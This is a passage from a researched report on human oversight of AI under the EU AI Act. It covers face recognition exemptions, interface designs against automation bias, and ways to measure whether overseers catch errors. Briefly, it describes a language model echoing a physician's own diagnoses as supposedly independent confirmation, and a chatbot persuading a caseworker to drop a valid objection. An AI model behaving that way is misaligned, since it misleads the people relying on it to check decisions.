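Article 26(10) bars only decisions based "solely" on the system's output. If a victim picks the matched person from a set of photographs, the police can say that they relied on two pieces of evidence. In a 2024 settlement over another wrongful arrest, Detroit agreed not to arrest anyone on the basis of a face match followed directly by a photo identification. Article 26(10) has no such provision. It also covers only decisions with an adverse legal effect, which include an arrest but may not include a brief stop to ask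 somebody's name.

Article 26(10) also requires police to obtain authorisation from a court or an administrative authority within 48 hours, but this will rarely catch a false match. The requirement covers targeted searches for a suspect, but not the initial identification of a potential suspect based on objective and verifiable facts. According to the European Commission, police carry out an initial identification to find out who somebody is, and a targeted search to find out where a known suspect is. In the searches that led them to Woodruff and Williams, police were trying to find out who somebody was, so they would probably have needed no authorisation under the Act.

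### The exemption for police and border authorities

The two-person rule does not cover systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The only reason given in Recital 73 is "the specificities" of those areas.

A police chief can't decide on her own that the exemption applies, because that judgement has to be made in law. Article 14(5) doesn't say whether the law must mention the two-person rule expressly, and it doesn't require the legislature to publish its reasons. The exemption removes only the second verification. The requirement for a trained overseer, the other parts of Article 14 and the bar in Article 26(10) still apply. But Article 12 refers to Article 14(5) to define whose identity the log must record, so it is unclear whether an exempt system's log has to name anybody.

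The exemption could cover most of the uses in which a false match does serious harm. The European Commission lists seven examples of remote biometric identification, and at least three are typical police work: finding a burglar from CCTV footage, a child abuser from images online, or a terrorist living undercover. Another is a broadcaster identifying public figures in its archive. If a country used the exemption in full, a broadcaster might need two people to label a politician in old footage, while a detective could act on a match after one person had checked it.

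Another example in the European Commission's 2025 guidelines leads to a similarly odd result. An organisation that uses live face recognition to look for missing children, without any police mandate, is not engaged in law enforcement, so it would have to follow the two-person rule with no possible exemption. If it did the same work on behalf of the police, a national law could exempt it.

Police can reasonably argue that requiring a second reviewer is disproportionate. Of the 2,077 alerts in the London figures, 10 were false. At the error rates in the table, one reviewer would confirm two false alerts and reject about 207 true ones. Two independent reviewers would confirm 0.4 false alerts on average and reject about 393 true ones. The second reviewer would thus prevent one or two wrongful stops but reject another 186 correct matches. Officers also have only seconds before the person disappears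 into the crowd.

That argument doesn't apply to a detective with a CCTV image and a list of twenty candidates. At least nineteen of the twenty are usually the wrong person, the suspect isn't about to walk past, and the next step may be an arrest. A check by a second examiner would take perhaps half an hour. A proportionate law could exempt urgent live alerts and keep the rule for searches of recorded footage, but Article 14(5) also allows a country to exempt law enforcement as a whole.

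It is unclear whether any member state has used the exemption yet. AESIA's guide mentions it but cites no Spanish law that relies on it, and the Commission's draft guidelines on biometric identification cite no national law either. Governments are under little pressure to decide before the rule starts to apply in December 2027. Article 26(10) also allows member states to pass stricter laws on the use of remote biometric identification with recorded material, so a parliament could instead require both a second examiner and evidence unrelated to the face before an arrest.

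## Which designs make people scrutinise AI outputs?

A screen that steers people towards an answer can lead two reviewers to make the same mistake as one reviewer working alone. Researchers have therefore tested screens that make people think before they accept an output. In one experiment, these screens reduced the share of wrong suggestions that people followed from 64% to 48%, but did not make people more accurate overall.

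### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the aim in Article 14(2), which is to reduce risks. They argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she meets four conditions:

- causal power: she can change what the system does or what follows from it;
- epistemic access: she knows enough to recognise a risk and choose a response;
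- self-control: she can decide what to do and carry it out, which includes keeping her attention on the task;
- fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk.

Suppose a benefits agency uses a high-risk system that flags claims for possible fraud, and a caseworker reviews each flag before the agency stops a payment. She lacks causal power if the agency stops the payment whatever she enters. She lacks epistemic access if she sees a risk score but no income records. Her self-control suffers if she is exhausted or the work is so monotonous that her mind wanders. Her intentions don't fit the role if her bonus depends on how many frauds she confirms.

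These conditions can affect one another. In the oversight experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), some participants had no meaningful choice about what to do before a drone crashed. They felt less knowledgeable than participants who had a choice and saw a weaker link between themselves and the crash.

Article 14(4) covers the first three conditions reasonably well, but Sterz and colleagues find little in it that corresponds to the fourth, fitting intentions. The Act's penalties, which they describe as a strong incentive to comply, affect the caseworker only indirectly.

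Sterz and colleagues also list 16 factors that help or hinder oversight, grouped into technical design, the individual and the working environment. The five design features, such as override controls and understandable outputs, contribute to causal power and epistemic access but not to self-control or fitting intentions. Those depend on factors such as motivation, exhaustion and job design. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) is slightly more optimistic about interfaces, suggesting that a satisfying design can make fitting intentions more likely, although designers can't remove a conflict of interest.

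The provider can therefore build the controls and display the information, but only the deployer can give the caseworker enough time, ensure that her decisions affect the outcome and avoid rewarding her for agreeing with the system.

### Twelve mistaken assumptions

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, lists twelve mistaken assumptions about oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). They fall into three groups:

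- Technology: systems will only operate in the conditions their designers expected, and will hand unusual cases to a person.
- Interaction: automation does not influence human judgement; a decision is not automated if a person supervises it; the supervisor has the authority to decide; people and machines work better together; the supervisor has adequate means to override the system; transparency and explanations improve oversight; and oversight can make up for a system's defects.
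- People: overseers know what to do, are able to do it and have fitting intentions.

Several of these assumptions failed in Poland, where the public employment service used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers could formally override it, but they had heavy workloads and no clear guidance on when to do so. According to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from their superiors.

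In Australia's Robodebt scheme, a system compared welfare recipients' declared income with tax data and generated debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but many processed them without checking them properly because performance targets rewarded volume. A better interface would have done little to improve these checks in either country while managers discouraged overrides or set such targets.

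### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

People who see a suggested answer first tend to judge the case from that starting point and notice evidence that fits it, which psychologists call anchoring. If the caseworker must record her own answer before she sees the fraud score, the score can't influence that answer, and any disagreement between the two becomes visible.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested 70 physicians in the United States, who diagnosed written cases with a customised version of the language model GPT-4. One group saw the AI's analysis before answering, while the other answered first and could revise after seeing it. Physicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they used the AI as a second opinion and 85% when they saw its analysis first.

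The three-point difference between the two orders was not statistically significant, and the trial was only large enough to detect differences of about ten points or more. But physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and the next steps.

This result does not favour answering first, but it provides little evidence about catching errors. The AI alone averaged 87%, so a design that led physicians to follow it more closely would tend to raise their scores. The researchers did not plant wrong answers to test which order helped physicians catch more of them.

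Answering first also took longer. Physicians who followed the instructions spent about twelve minutes per case, compared with ten and a half when the AI went first. Answering first can also bias the AI towards the person's answer. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent analysis contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had answered first, and 3% of the time when the AI had. The benefits agency should therefore store the system's output before the caseworker answers. Otherwise a language model could repeat her opinion and appear to confirm it.

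Giving a first answer can also make people stubborn. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analyses 206 decisions by 27 people whose first answer differed from the AI's. The more confident they were, the less likely they were to adopt the AI's answer, even after the researchers accounted for whether the AI and the person were right. A caseworker who is sure of herself may therefore resist a flag whether it is wrong or correct.

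Recording the caseworker's first answer also helps the agency tell whether the score changed her mind. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that nobody can infer reliance when a person's initial decision and the AI's advice agree.

### Making people stop and think

Asking people to answer before they see the AI's output is a cognitive forcing function, a measure that interrupts quick, habitual thinking at the moment of decision. Medicine and aviation have long used others, such as checklists and a pause before a doctor settles on a diagnosis.

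In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three forcing designs with 199 online participants. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI was set up to identify the right ingredient in 75% of the meals and a wrong one in the rest. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. In the forcing designs, participants had to answer first, click to request the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

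| Picking the ingredient to replace | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, but people without any AI still did much better on those questions. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference among the three forcing designs, so their experiment gives no reason to prefer making people answer first over making them wait briefly.

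Overall accuracy hardly changed. The averages imply that when the AI was right, participants in the forcing designs were right about 67% of the time, compared with 72% for those who saw the suggestion immediately. A benefits agency might accept missing some fraud because staff rejected correct flags, if they also followed fewer wrong ones and so accused fewer innocent people.

Participants found the forcing designs more complex. When the AI was wrong, they performed best with the systems they trusted and liked least. An agency that let its staff choose the design they preferred could easily end up with the one that helped them least to catch errors.

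The forcing designs also helped some people more than others. Buçinca and colleagues divided participants by need for cognition, a measure of how much people enjoy mental effort. When the AI was wrong, the designs raised the share of fully correct answers, including the best replacement, from 2% to 11% among people who scored high on this measure. Among those who scored low, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which was not statistically significant. If a benefits office used these designs, a wrongly flagged claimant's chance of having the error caught could depend more heavily on which caseworker opened the file.

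The participants were members of the public who spent about 15 minutes on a task with no serious consequences. A 30-second wait might work less well on caseworkers who have sat through it thousands of times. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the strictest measures only where they are likely to improve the decision.

### Prompts when the person and the AI disagree

Disagreement between the person and the AI is an obvious trigger for such a measure. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, randomised 96 physicians in China into four groups of 24. All diagnosed ten written cases before seeing ChatGPT's advice. Physicians in one group received prompts about responsibility when their diagnosis differed from ChatGPT's, and they reached a final accuracy of 72%, compared with 59% in the control group.

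Another group read that physicians bear full responsibility for the diagnosis, and its accuracy was 60%, almost the same as the control group's. This fits the earlier finding that telling pilots they were accountable did not reliably make them check. A reminder may work better when it concerns a specific conflict the person can resolve.

The prompted physicians also revised their diagnoses more often than the control group. Liu and Wu report accuracy across all ten cases, so the improvement may have come from accepting good advice rather than rejecting bad advice. The prompts can't help when the physician and the AI make the same mistake, because then there is no disagreement. Liu and Wu acknowledge that the effect could fade as people get used to the prompts.

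### Explanations

Explanations can make people more likely to accept wrong outputs as well as right ones. They are meant to let the caseworker see why the system flagged a claim and recognise a bad reason, but evaluating every explanation takes effort. Buçinca and colleagues argue that people often treat the presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent.

The psychiatric study by Jacobs and colleagues also tested explanations. According to the EDPS, the study's 220 clinicians became less accurate when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation. The EDPS also cites work by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) which suggests that well-designed explanations can reduce automation bias. Participants in that research valued explanations most when the task was hard, the explanation was simple and they had an incentive such as money.

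These findings are compatible if an explanation helps mainly when checking it is easier than redoing the task. For example, a caseworker has nothing to check if the explanation is "Unusual income pattern". If it is "The employer reported €1,150 for March and the claimant declared nothing", she can compare the two records in seconds.

People may not read an explanation even when they could check it. In the meal experiment, the screen listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. When the AI was wrong, the list omitted the main source of carbohydrates, so participants could have found the error by comparing the list with the photograph. Among those who were shown the suggestion immediately, only 8% picked the right ingredient.

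Explanations may help only if the design makes people use them. *First Impressions* (2026) cites a study by Li and colleagues in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and improved decisions in diabetes prediction. Letting people question a chatbot is less certain to help. According to the research reviewed in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), conversation can help people rely on an AI more appropriately than a fixed explanation does, but it can also lead to over-reliance when the AI is wrong. For example, a chatbot can persuade a caseworker to drop a valid objection.

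### Confidence scores and routing

A confidence score should show the caseworker which flags need the most attention. The EDPS recommends such scores, and *First Impressions* cites a study by Zhang and colleagues in which the scores helped people match their trust to the system's reliability. But people don't always act on them. Participants in the meal experiment did no better when they were told the AI was uncertain, and the knee-scan clinicians were misled most often where the displayed confidence was lowest.

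The software can instead use the uncertainty to decide which cases go to a person. Sterz and colleagues describe one method, conformal prediction, in which the system produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen minimum probability. If the set has one answer, the system proceeds alone, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. On some tasks, researchers found that people and the system together were more accurate when the person could choose only from that set.

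Routing lets the agency concentrate its staff time on the least certain flags. Suppose the fraud system produces 1,000 flags, of which 50 are wrong, and the 200 least certain flags include 40 of the wrong ones. If caseworkers review only those 200, they have five times as long for each file. One in five of the flags they see is wrong instead of one in twenty, which should also make errors easier to notice, because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

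However, nobody would review the other ten wrong flags. Stopping those payments automatically could also breach the General Data Protection Regulation's limits on automated decisions. The agency could use routing to decide how long to spend on each file and still have somebody examine every flag before stopping a payment.

Routing also depends on the system identifying difficult cases, and the EDPS warns against assuming that it will. It cites Babylon Health's symptom checker, used in the British health service, which it says failed to detect serious conditions such as heart attacks. A system that misses a heart attack may also fail to flag the case as uncertain. For welfare claims, the EDPS suggests that the system hand over cases with certain features, such as conflicting income records or hardship without documents. An agency can write rules for some of these features without relying on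 the system's confidence.

### Caseload and pace

Every measure described so far takes time. Physicians needed twelve minutes per case when they answered first. At that rate, a caseworker would finish 40 files in an eight-hour day, and an agency that expected 400 from one caseworker would need ten.

The evidence for limiting caseloads is mostly indirect. Barot attributes people's deference under time pressure to an attempt to save mental effort, and the EDPS cites aviation research that found time pressure can worsen automation bias. An agency can't determine from these findings whether to set the limit at 40 files a day or 80. It would have to try different caseloads and compare the quality of the decisions.

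If the agency keeps its daily target, a compulsory 30-second wait leaves the caseworker 30 seconds less to read each file. The wait helps only if she can examine the records during it and the agency lowers the target to match.

Too little activity can also weaken oversight. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a person monitoring a fleet of self-driving vehicles that rarely go wrong. They recommend designing the job to offer variety, autonomy and feedback. A caseworker who spent part of the week investigating claims herself might stay more alert than one who only reviewed flags, and would keep the skills to recognise a mistaken flag.

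### Written reasons

Having to justify a decision can make people gather more information before making it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) lists stating reasons for acceptance or rejection among the methods that have reduced over-reliance. None of the designs in the meal experiment required reasons, so its results can't support this measure.

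How carefully people scrutinise outputs depends partly on which decisions they must justify. Sterz and colleagues warn that people may leave an output unchanged if they have to file a report whenever they override it and doubt that they can justify doing so. Yet the EDPS mentions that operators might have to explain a rejection, without suggesting the same for an approval. If only rejections require a form, approving an output is quicker than rejecting it.

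Requiring a reason for both removes that difference, but caseworkers will soon fill a free-text box with stock phrases. Asking them to mark the record that decided the case takes less time, and a colleague can check whether the record supports their answer.

### Redesigning a fraud flag

Suppose a woman worked from January to June and claimed benefits from July to December. The fraud system spreads her earnings evenly over twelve months, so she appears to have earned money while claiming. The caseworker's screen shows the woman's name, "Fraud risk: high (91)" in red and a large "Confirm" button. To reject the flag, the caseworker has to open a menu, select a code and write a justification for their manager.

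The agency could ask the provider for a screen that works like this:

1. The caseworker first sees the declared income and the employer's monthly reports, without the score. She answers whether they show undeclared income, with "cannot tell" as an option, and marks the record that decided it.
2. The software saves her answer. It then shows the flag, which it had stored beforehand, and the figures behind it next to the monthly records.
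3. If her answer and the flag disagree, the software asks her to look again at the records that conflict.
4. She upholds the flag, rejects it or requests more evidence. The three buttons are the same size and need the same number of clicks, and each requires her to mark a record or name the missing one.

On the first screen, the caseworker can confirm the flag without learning when the woman worked. On the second, the caseworker sees the monthly reports before the score, and they show that the earnings stopped in June. The evidence for these changes varies in strength.

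| Change | Support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Answer before seeing the score | In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people followed fewer wrong suggestions with forcing designs | Everett and colleagues found no overall gain from this order |
| Underlying records next to the flag | Sterz and colleagues argue that overseers need to understand a system's input as well as its output | People may overlook an error that is visible on the screen |
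| Prompt after a disagreement | Accuracy was 72% with prompts and 59% without in Liu and Wu's experiment | Small groups; the effect may fade |
| Rejecting as easy as upholding | Sterz and colleagues' warning about reports on overrides | A plausible argument without a direct test |

The caseworker still knows that the claim is in the fraud queue, which suggests an answer before she opens the file. The agency could weaken that cue by mixing in ordinary claims, but she would then have more files to read. The agency would also have to test the whole screen on its own staff, because the experiments tested the screen's parts separately, on meals and medical cases.

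The provider could build all four steps, and Article 14(3) gives it a basis for doing so. But the provider could not stop the agency from setting a target for confirmed frauds, which would give the caseworker a reason to keep looking until she found a record that supported the flag.

### Where a better screen is not enough

When people must answer before seeing the AI's output, the quality of their answers depends on their own ability. In the meal experiment, people without AI picked the right ingredient only 49% of the time on the questions the AI got wrong. Asking a new caseworker for her opinion first won't teach her to read an employer's payroll report. She may also reject correct flags, or learn to choose "cannot tell" and leave the decision to somebody else.

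Even experts have nothing to check some AI outputs against. The EDPS notes that people often have no natural baseline for judging a credit score. A bank employee can verify an applicant's income, but she can't look up whether he will repay a loan over the next five years. Her independent judgement is another prediction, and possibly a worse one. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that organisations automate a task because the machine does it better, then ask a person to monitor whether the machine does it well. She called this monitoring "an impossible task", since the person can judge only whether a result seems acceptable.

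The EDPS recommends simpler models for such decisions, with rules that people can read directly. An overseer can then object to a rule, such as one that penalises applicants for changing jobs, even if she can't predict whether a particular applicant will default.

Omissions are hard to catch when a language model summarises a long text. If a model reduces a 200-page benefits file to two pages, the caseworker can check the summary's statements against the file. To find out what the summary left out, she has to read the file herself, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. Links to the source pages help her catch incorrect statements but not omissions.

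AI agents, which carry out a series of actions by themselves, can also act too fast for people to scrutinise each action. If an agent that processes claims takes 600 actions an hour, a person approving each one has six seconds per action. Calling on a person only in an emergency is no safer, because people are bad at taking over suddenly. The EDPS cites the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while its safety driver was watching a television programme on her phone.

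A designer can slow the agent down, or let it read files and draft letters freely but require approval before it stops a payment. The caseworker then has far fewer decisions to make and could use the redesigned screen for each one. For the agent's other actions, she can mostly only correct mistakes afterwards. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, calls this second-degree oversight, because the overseer can reverse the initial decision but cannot influence it. If the agent has already sent a claimant an accusation of fraud, a stop button will prevent the next letter, but somebody still has to find and withdraw the first.

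## How can real scrutiny be told from a formal sign-off?

Even with the best interface, an overseer's approval can still be a formal sign-off. The easiest statistic to collect is the override rate, the share of a system's outputs that overseers change or reject. Spanish police officers had the final say over software that rated the danger to victims of domestic violence, and they changed about 5% of its ratings. Polish job-centre staff changed fewer than 1% of the profiles that an algorithm gave to unemployed people. Rates this low raise suspicion, but to know whether its staff are checking outputs, an organisation has to measure how many wrong ones they correct and how many right ones they wrongly change.

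### Risk ratings in Spain

Since 2007, Spain's Interior Ministry has used a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a man will again attack the partner or former partner who reported him. An officer marks each indicator on a form as present or absent, and the software weights the answers, adds them up and assigns one of five risk levels. The police must then take the protective measures for that level, which range from little more than advice for the woman at the lowest to a permanent guard at the highest.

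The VioGén form ends with a question about whether the officer agrees with the result. *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja* (González Álvarez, López Ossorio and Muñoz Rivas, 2018) reports that officers agreed about 95% of the time, and that those who disagreed could enter another level and give their reasons. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) gives the same figure, but both take it from a single 2014 publication, and the ministry has replaced the forms several times since. Officials still put acceptance at about 95% a decade later, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024).

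Officers had several reasons to agree with the software. They had to write a justification only if they disagreed. Eticas cites research in which officers relied more on the software when the pandemic increased their workload. Critics quoted in AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) said that few officers had enough training in gender issues. By the time of the audit, officers could also raise a risk level but not lower it, so the record showed an unchanged score even when an officer thought the level was too high.

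The Star reports that in a judicial review of 98 killings, VioGén had rated 55 of the women as being at negligible or low risk. These ratings weren't necessarily errors that an alert officer should have caught. A low risk is not zero, so a killing doesn't prove that the estimate was wrong when the officer accepted it. The two lowest levels also covered 87% of active cases in 2021, so they probably accounted for a smaller share of the killings than of the cases. To judge the officers, we would need to know what information they had that the form left out.

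Martínez Garay, García Ortiz and colleagues describe the version of VioGén used until 2024 as classical statistics rather than artificial intelligence, so Article 14 might not cover a system like it. VioGén 2 replaced it in January 2025. According to the Ministry of Territorial Policy and Democratic Memory (2025), the head of the responsible unit said better calibration had reduced the risk of error. If so, the old override rate is an even poorer guide to how officers work now.

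### Profiles in Poland

Some managers discouraged overrides of the Polish profiling system. According to GISWatch, the system scored each piece of information about an unemployed person from 0 to 8. The total placed the person in one of three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. The Berlin research institute HIIG puts the shares of people in the three profiles at 2%, 65% and 33%.

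The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights organisation, reported that job-centre staff changed fewer than one profile in a hundred. It attributed this to lack of time, fear of repercussions from supervisors and a belief that the system was objective. But in a government evaluation described in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, 44% of job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. Staff who don't trust a system can therefore still leave its outputs alone because they lack the time or backing to change them, and a course on automation bias would do little to help them.

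The override rate also leaves out what staff did before the profile appeared. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* describes how counsellors had to fit answers to open questions into fixed options. According to HIIG, the question about the main obstacle to returning to work had 22 options. A counsellor who wanted a different profile could have picked a different option, and nobody would have recorded an override.

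### Two rates instead of one

If a system produces 1,000 outputs and 50 are wrong, an overseer who changes only ten outputs can correct at most 20% of the errors. A very low override rate can therefore show that oversight is failing, provided the organisation knows roughly how often the system is wrong. A higher rate proves much less, because some of the outputs the overseer changed may have been correct.

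| Outputs changed | Wrong outputs corrected (of 50) | Right outputs spoiled (of 950) | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 (20%) | 0 | 40 |
| 50 | 50 (100%) | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 25 (50%) | 25 (2.6%) | 50 |
| 50 | 0 | 50 (5.3%) | 100 |

The last three overseers all have a 5% override rate, the same as the Spanish police. One removes every error, one leaves the number of errors unchanged, and one doubles it.

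The correction rate, *c*, is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer replaces with right ones. The spoilage rate, *s*, is the share of right outputs that she replaces with wrong ones. If *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong before review, the share that are wrong afterwards is:

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)s

Review reduces the number of errors only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the system's error rate, *c* is the share of its errors that the overseer corrects, and *s* is the share of its correct outputs that she wrongly changes. If the system is wrong in 5% of cases and she corrects 60% of its errors, she must wrongly change fewer than about 3.2% of its correct outputs. If the system is wrong in only 1% of cases, the limit falls to about 0.6%. The formula counts all errors equally. An agency that considers a false accusation of fraud worse than a missed fraud should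 give false accusations more weight.

The clinicians in the knee-scan experiment would pass this test easily. They gave the right diagnosis in about two-thirds of the cases the AI got wrong, and the published figures imply that they replaced no more than about 1% of its right answers with wrong ones. But the researchers could calculate these rates only because they knew the correct diagnosis for every scan. Employers and public agencies usually don't have correct answers to compare against.

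### Planting known errors

An organisation can create cases with known answers by seeding errors, which means placing wrong outputs in the workflow to see whether overseers catch them. Airports have long done something similar with threat image projection, software that inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The software then displays whether the screener caught or missed the artificial threat, and if she flagged the bag, she can examine its real contents. The airport learns what share of the projected threats each screener detects during ordinary work.

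The airport needs a large library of images, because screeners would otherwise learn to recognise them. EU aviation security rules accept this method as part of screeners' recurrent training only if the library holds at least 6,000 images.

Airports can also use the results to study working conditions. In *When and Why Threats Go Undetected* (2016), Meuter and Lacherez analysed four months of projected threats at an airport. Screeners detected fewer of them on longer shifts with many bags, and on busy shifts the decline appeared within the first ten minutes. A benefits agency could use seeded errors to find out whether its caseworkers catch fewer mistakes at 80 files a day than at 40.

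If the agency plants 100 false fraud flags over several months and its caseworkers reject 60 of them, the correction rate for such errors is probably between 50% and 70%. The agency would learn nothing about omission errors unless it also planted fraudulent claims that the system had not flagged. It would have to measure the spoilage rate separately, on flags it knows to be correct.

The seeds also need to resemble the system's own mistakes, which tend to occur in cases that people find hard too. The agency could copy the pattern of errors that claimants have exposed on appeal, such as earnings spread over the wrong months. It should use few seeds, because people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Adding 50 seeds to a workload with five natural errors would make the caseworkers look more alert than they usually are. A permanent programme could still be worthwhile, since it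 might keep them more alert.

### Seeds among real people

Projecting a fake bomb onto an airport X-ray image to test a screener delays the passenger by a few seconds. If a hospital gave a real nurse a wrongly low rank to test its recruiter, and the recruiter missed the error, the nurse could miss out on a job. The hospital should use invented applicants or copies of closed files instead. Closed files contain personal data, so the hospital would need a legal basis for reusing them.

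Even an invented applicant can harm real ones by pushing them down the list or taking an interview slot. The software should therefore remove the invented applicant as soon as the recruiter has decided, and before the hospital acts on the ranking. Invented cases are riskier in police work, because an invented high-risk victim could draw officers away from a real one. The police would do better to test their staff on closed cases outside live operations.

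Invented people are also easy to spot if their phone number doesn't work or their employer has never heard of them. Once a few recruiters recognise a seed, they will probably tell their colleagues. Managers can also cheat by planting easy errors before an audit. If the hospital rewards recruiters only for catching seeds, their safest strategy is to challenge every ranking, which would raise both the correction rate and the spoilage rate.

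Staff may see the seeded test cases as a trap. The hospital could tell them that the programme exists, explain each test case after they make their decision, and respond to poor results by first examining the workload and the screen. Airport screeners accept similar tests as part of the job, but they also get immediate feedback.

### Reviewing a sample again

Instead of planting test cases, the agency can have a second person decide a random sample of real cases without seeing the system's output or the first caseworker's decision. The sample must include cases where the caseworker accepted the output, because rechecking only overrides would reveal correct outputs that staff wrongly changed but not incorrect outputs that they accepted. Appeals can't replace a random sample either, because people who wrongly receive money rarely complain.

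Blind re-review uses natural errors, but it takes a lot of work. If the system is wrong in 5% of cases, a sample of 200 contains about ten errors. If the caseworkers corrected five of them, their true correction rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 81%. To collect 100 errors, the second reviewer would have to read about 2,000 files, which would take 400 hours at twelve minutes each.

The second reviewer will also make mistakes. Some will be the same as the first caseworker's, and the agency will count those shared wrong answers as right. When the two disagree, a third person or further evidence has to settle the case.

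### Decision times

Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could check the time stamps of oversight decisions for signs of poor attention. A recruiter who approves 60 rankings in a minute has not read 60 CVs. But a long decision time doesn't prove she read them. She may have left a file open while answering the phone, or looked at the CVs without taking much in, as people may have done in the circuit-board experiment.

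Decision times are more useful for choosing which files to review again. The agency could check an extra sample of very fast approvals to see whether they contain more missed errors than the rest. It may first have to ask the provider to record the times, because Article 12 expressly requires start and end times only for remote biometric identification.

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) proposes surveying practitioners about how often they override AI systems, and observing them at work. A survey could reveal pressure from managers that logs don't record. But the override counts should come from the logs, since even professional pilots have remembered checking signals that never appeared.

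All these methods need data on many decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a single decision will rarely prove automation bias, because a person who approves a wrong output may have examined it carefully and still made a mistake. A claimant who wants to challenge one decision would therefore need access to the agency's records of many others.

### Comparing people with and without the system

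To measure how far a system misleads its overseers, an organisation also needs to know how they would have decided without it. It could randomly hide the output in a small share of cases and compare the decisions. In the knee-scan experiment, this kind of comparison shows that when the AI was wrong, its output raised the clinicians' error rate by only about ten percentage points, because they would have made many of the mistakes anyway.

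The organisation should also compare the reviewed decisions with the system's own outputs. If the unreviewed outputs contain fewer errors, the overseers are doing net harm, however carefully they read. This is a realistic possibility. Wilson and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and others of more than a hundred studies, in which people working with AI performed worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains.

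### Checklists and experiments

An auditor has to decide how much of this evidence to demand. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes options ranging from checklists to experiments. A checklist might cover whether the overseer has learned about automation bias and been trained on the system's limits, and whether there is a stop button. In an experiment, overseers would monitor the system for a set time while researchers recorded whether the overseers detected bad outputs, intervened when necessary and made accurate overrides.

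Checklists are inexpensive and familiar to auditors, but an organisation can tick every box without overseeing anything effectively. Adding more boxes doesn't solve this, because the list of skills, working hours and screen features that might matter has no natural end.

Experiments measure effectiveness directly, but they require people trained in psychology or human-computer interaction, and the results may not apply to another workplace. It is also unclear whether a company must repeat the experiment after every software update or change of staff. Langer and colleagues worry that small companies without a compliance department might give up on AI because they can't tell what the law requires. They also warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, especially if the company can justify it afterwards.

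They suggest combining the two, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist gives an unclear result. That trigger would miss the most worrying organisations. A hospital with a trained recruiter, a working override button and 400 approvals a day would get a clear result on the checklist. The trigger should instead be a sign that people may not be checking, such as very fast approvals or an override rate far below the system's known error rate.

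The provider and the deployer could also share the testing. The software firm could test each major version of its ranking screen with recruiters from several customers, and measure both rates on applications with known answers. The hospital would then need only a few seeded errors and a small blind re-review to check whether its own workload made the results worse. If the hospital set its pass mark before seeing the results, it could not declare whatever rate it found to be good enough.

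### When the right answer is in dispute

These methods all assume that somebody can say which outputs are wrong, but people often disagree about which hiring outputs are unfair. In a hiring example that Laux and Ruschemeier discuss, the selection rates are 0.30 for women and 0.40 for men. The ratio between them is 75%, below the provider's 80% threshold, so the provider would call the result unfair.

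But those rates came from only three women and four men. Seven interviews can't be split more evenly, so one sex would fall below the threshold however the hospital divided them. An overseer who accepted this result might have missed an error or understood the numbers better than the provider did.

A larger group removes the problem of chance but not the dispute. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply, and the tool invites the 300 women and 400 men who hold the professional registration that the job requires. It has made no mistake on any individual application, but the women's invitation rate is 75% of the men's, below the 80% threshold. If the recruiter invites 20 more women, their rate rises to 0.32, which is 80% of the men's. On the first view she has made 20 correct outputs wrong, and on the second she has corrected an unfair selection. The hospital can't calculate either rate until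 it has chosen between these views.

Langer and colleagues note that fairness has several definitions and that no system can satisfy them all at once. EU non-discrimination law has no simple formula either. According to Laux and Ruschemeier, it has relied less on statistics than on context and judges' intuition, so the hospital may not get an authoritative answer until someone sues.

The hospital can still test the parts of the job that people agree on. It can plant a misread diploma and see whether the recruiter catches it, or check whether the recruiter notices the gap in selection rates and reports it to someone with the authority to investigate. It can also give recruiters two copies of the same application, one with a woman's name and one with a man's, to see whether they decide differently. But a recruiter could treat both copies alike and still apply a rule that excludes more women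 than men, such as rejecting anyone who has taken a career break.

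## How will the duty be specified and enforced?

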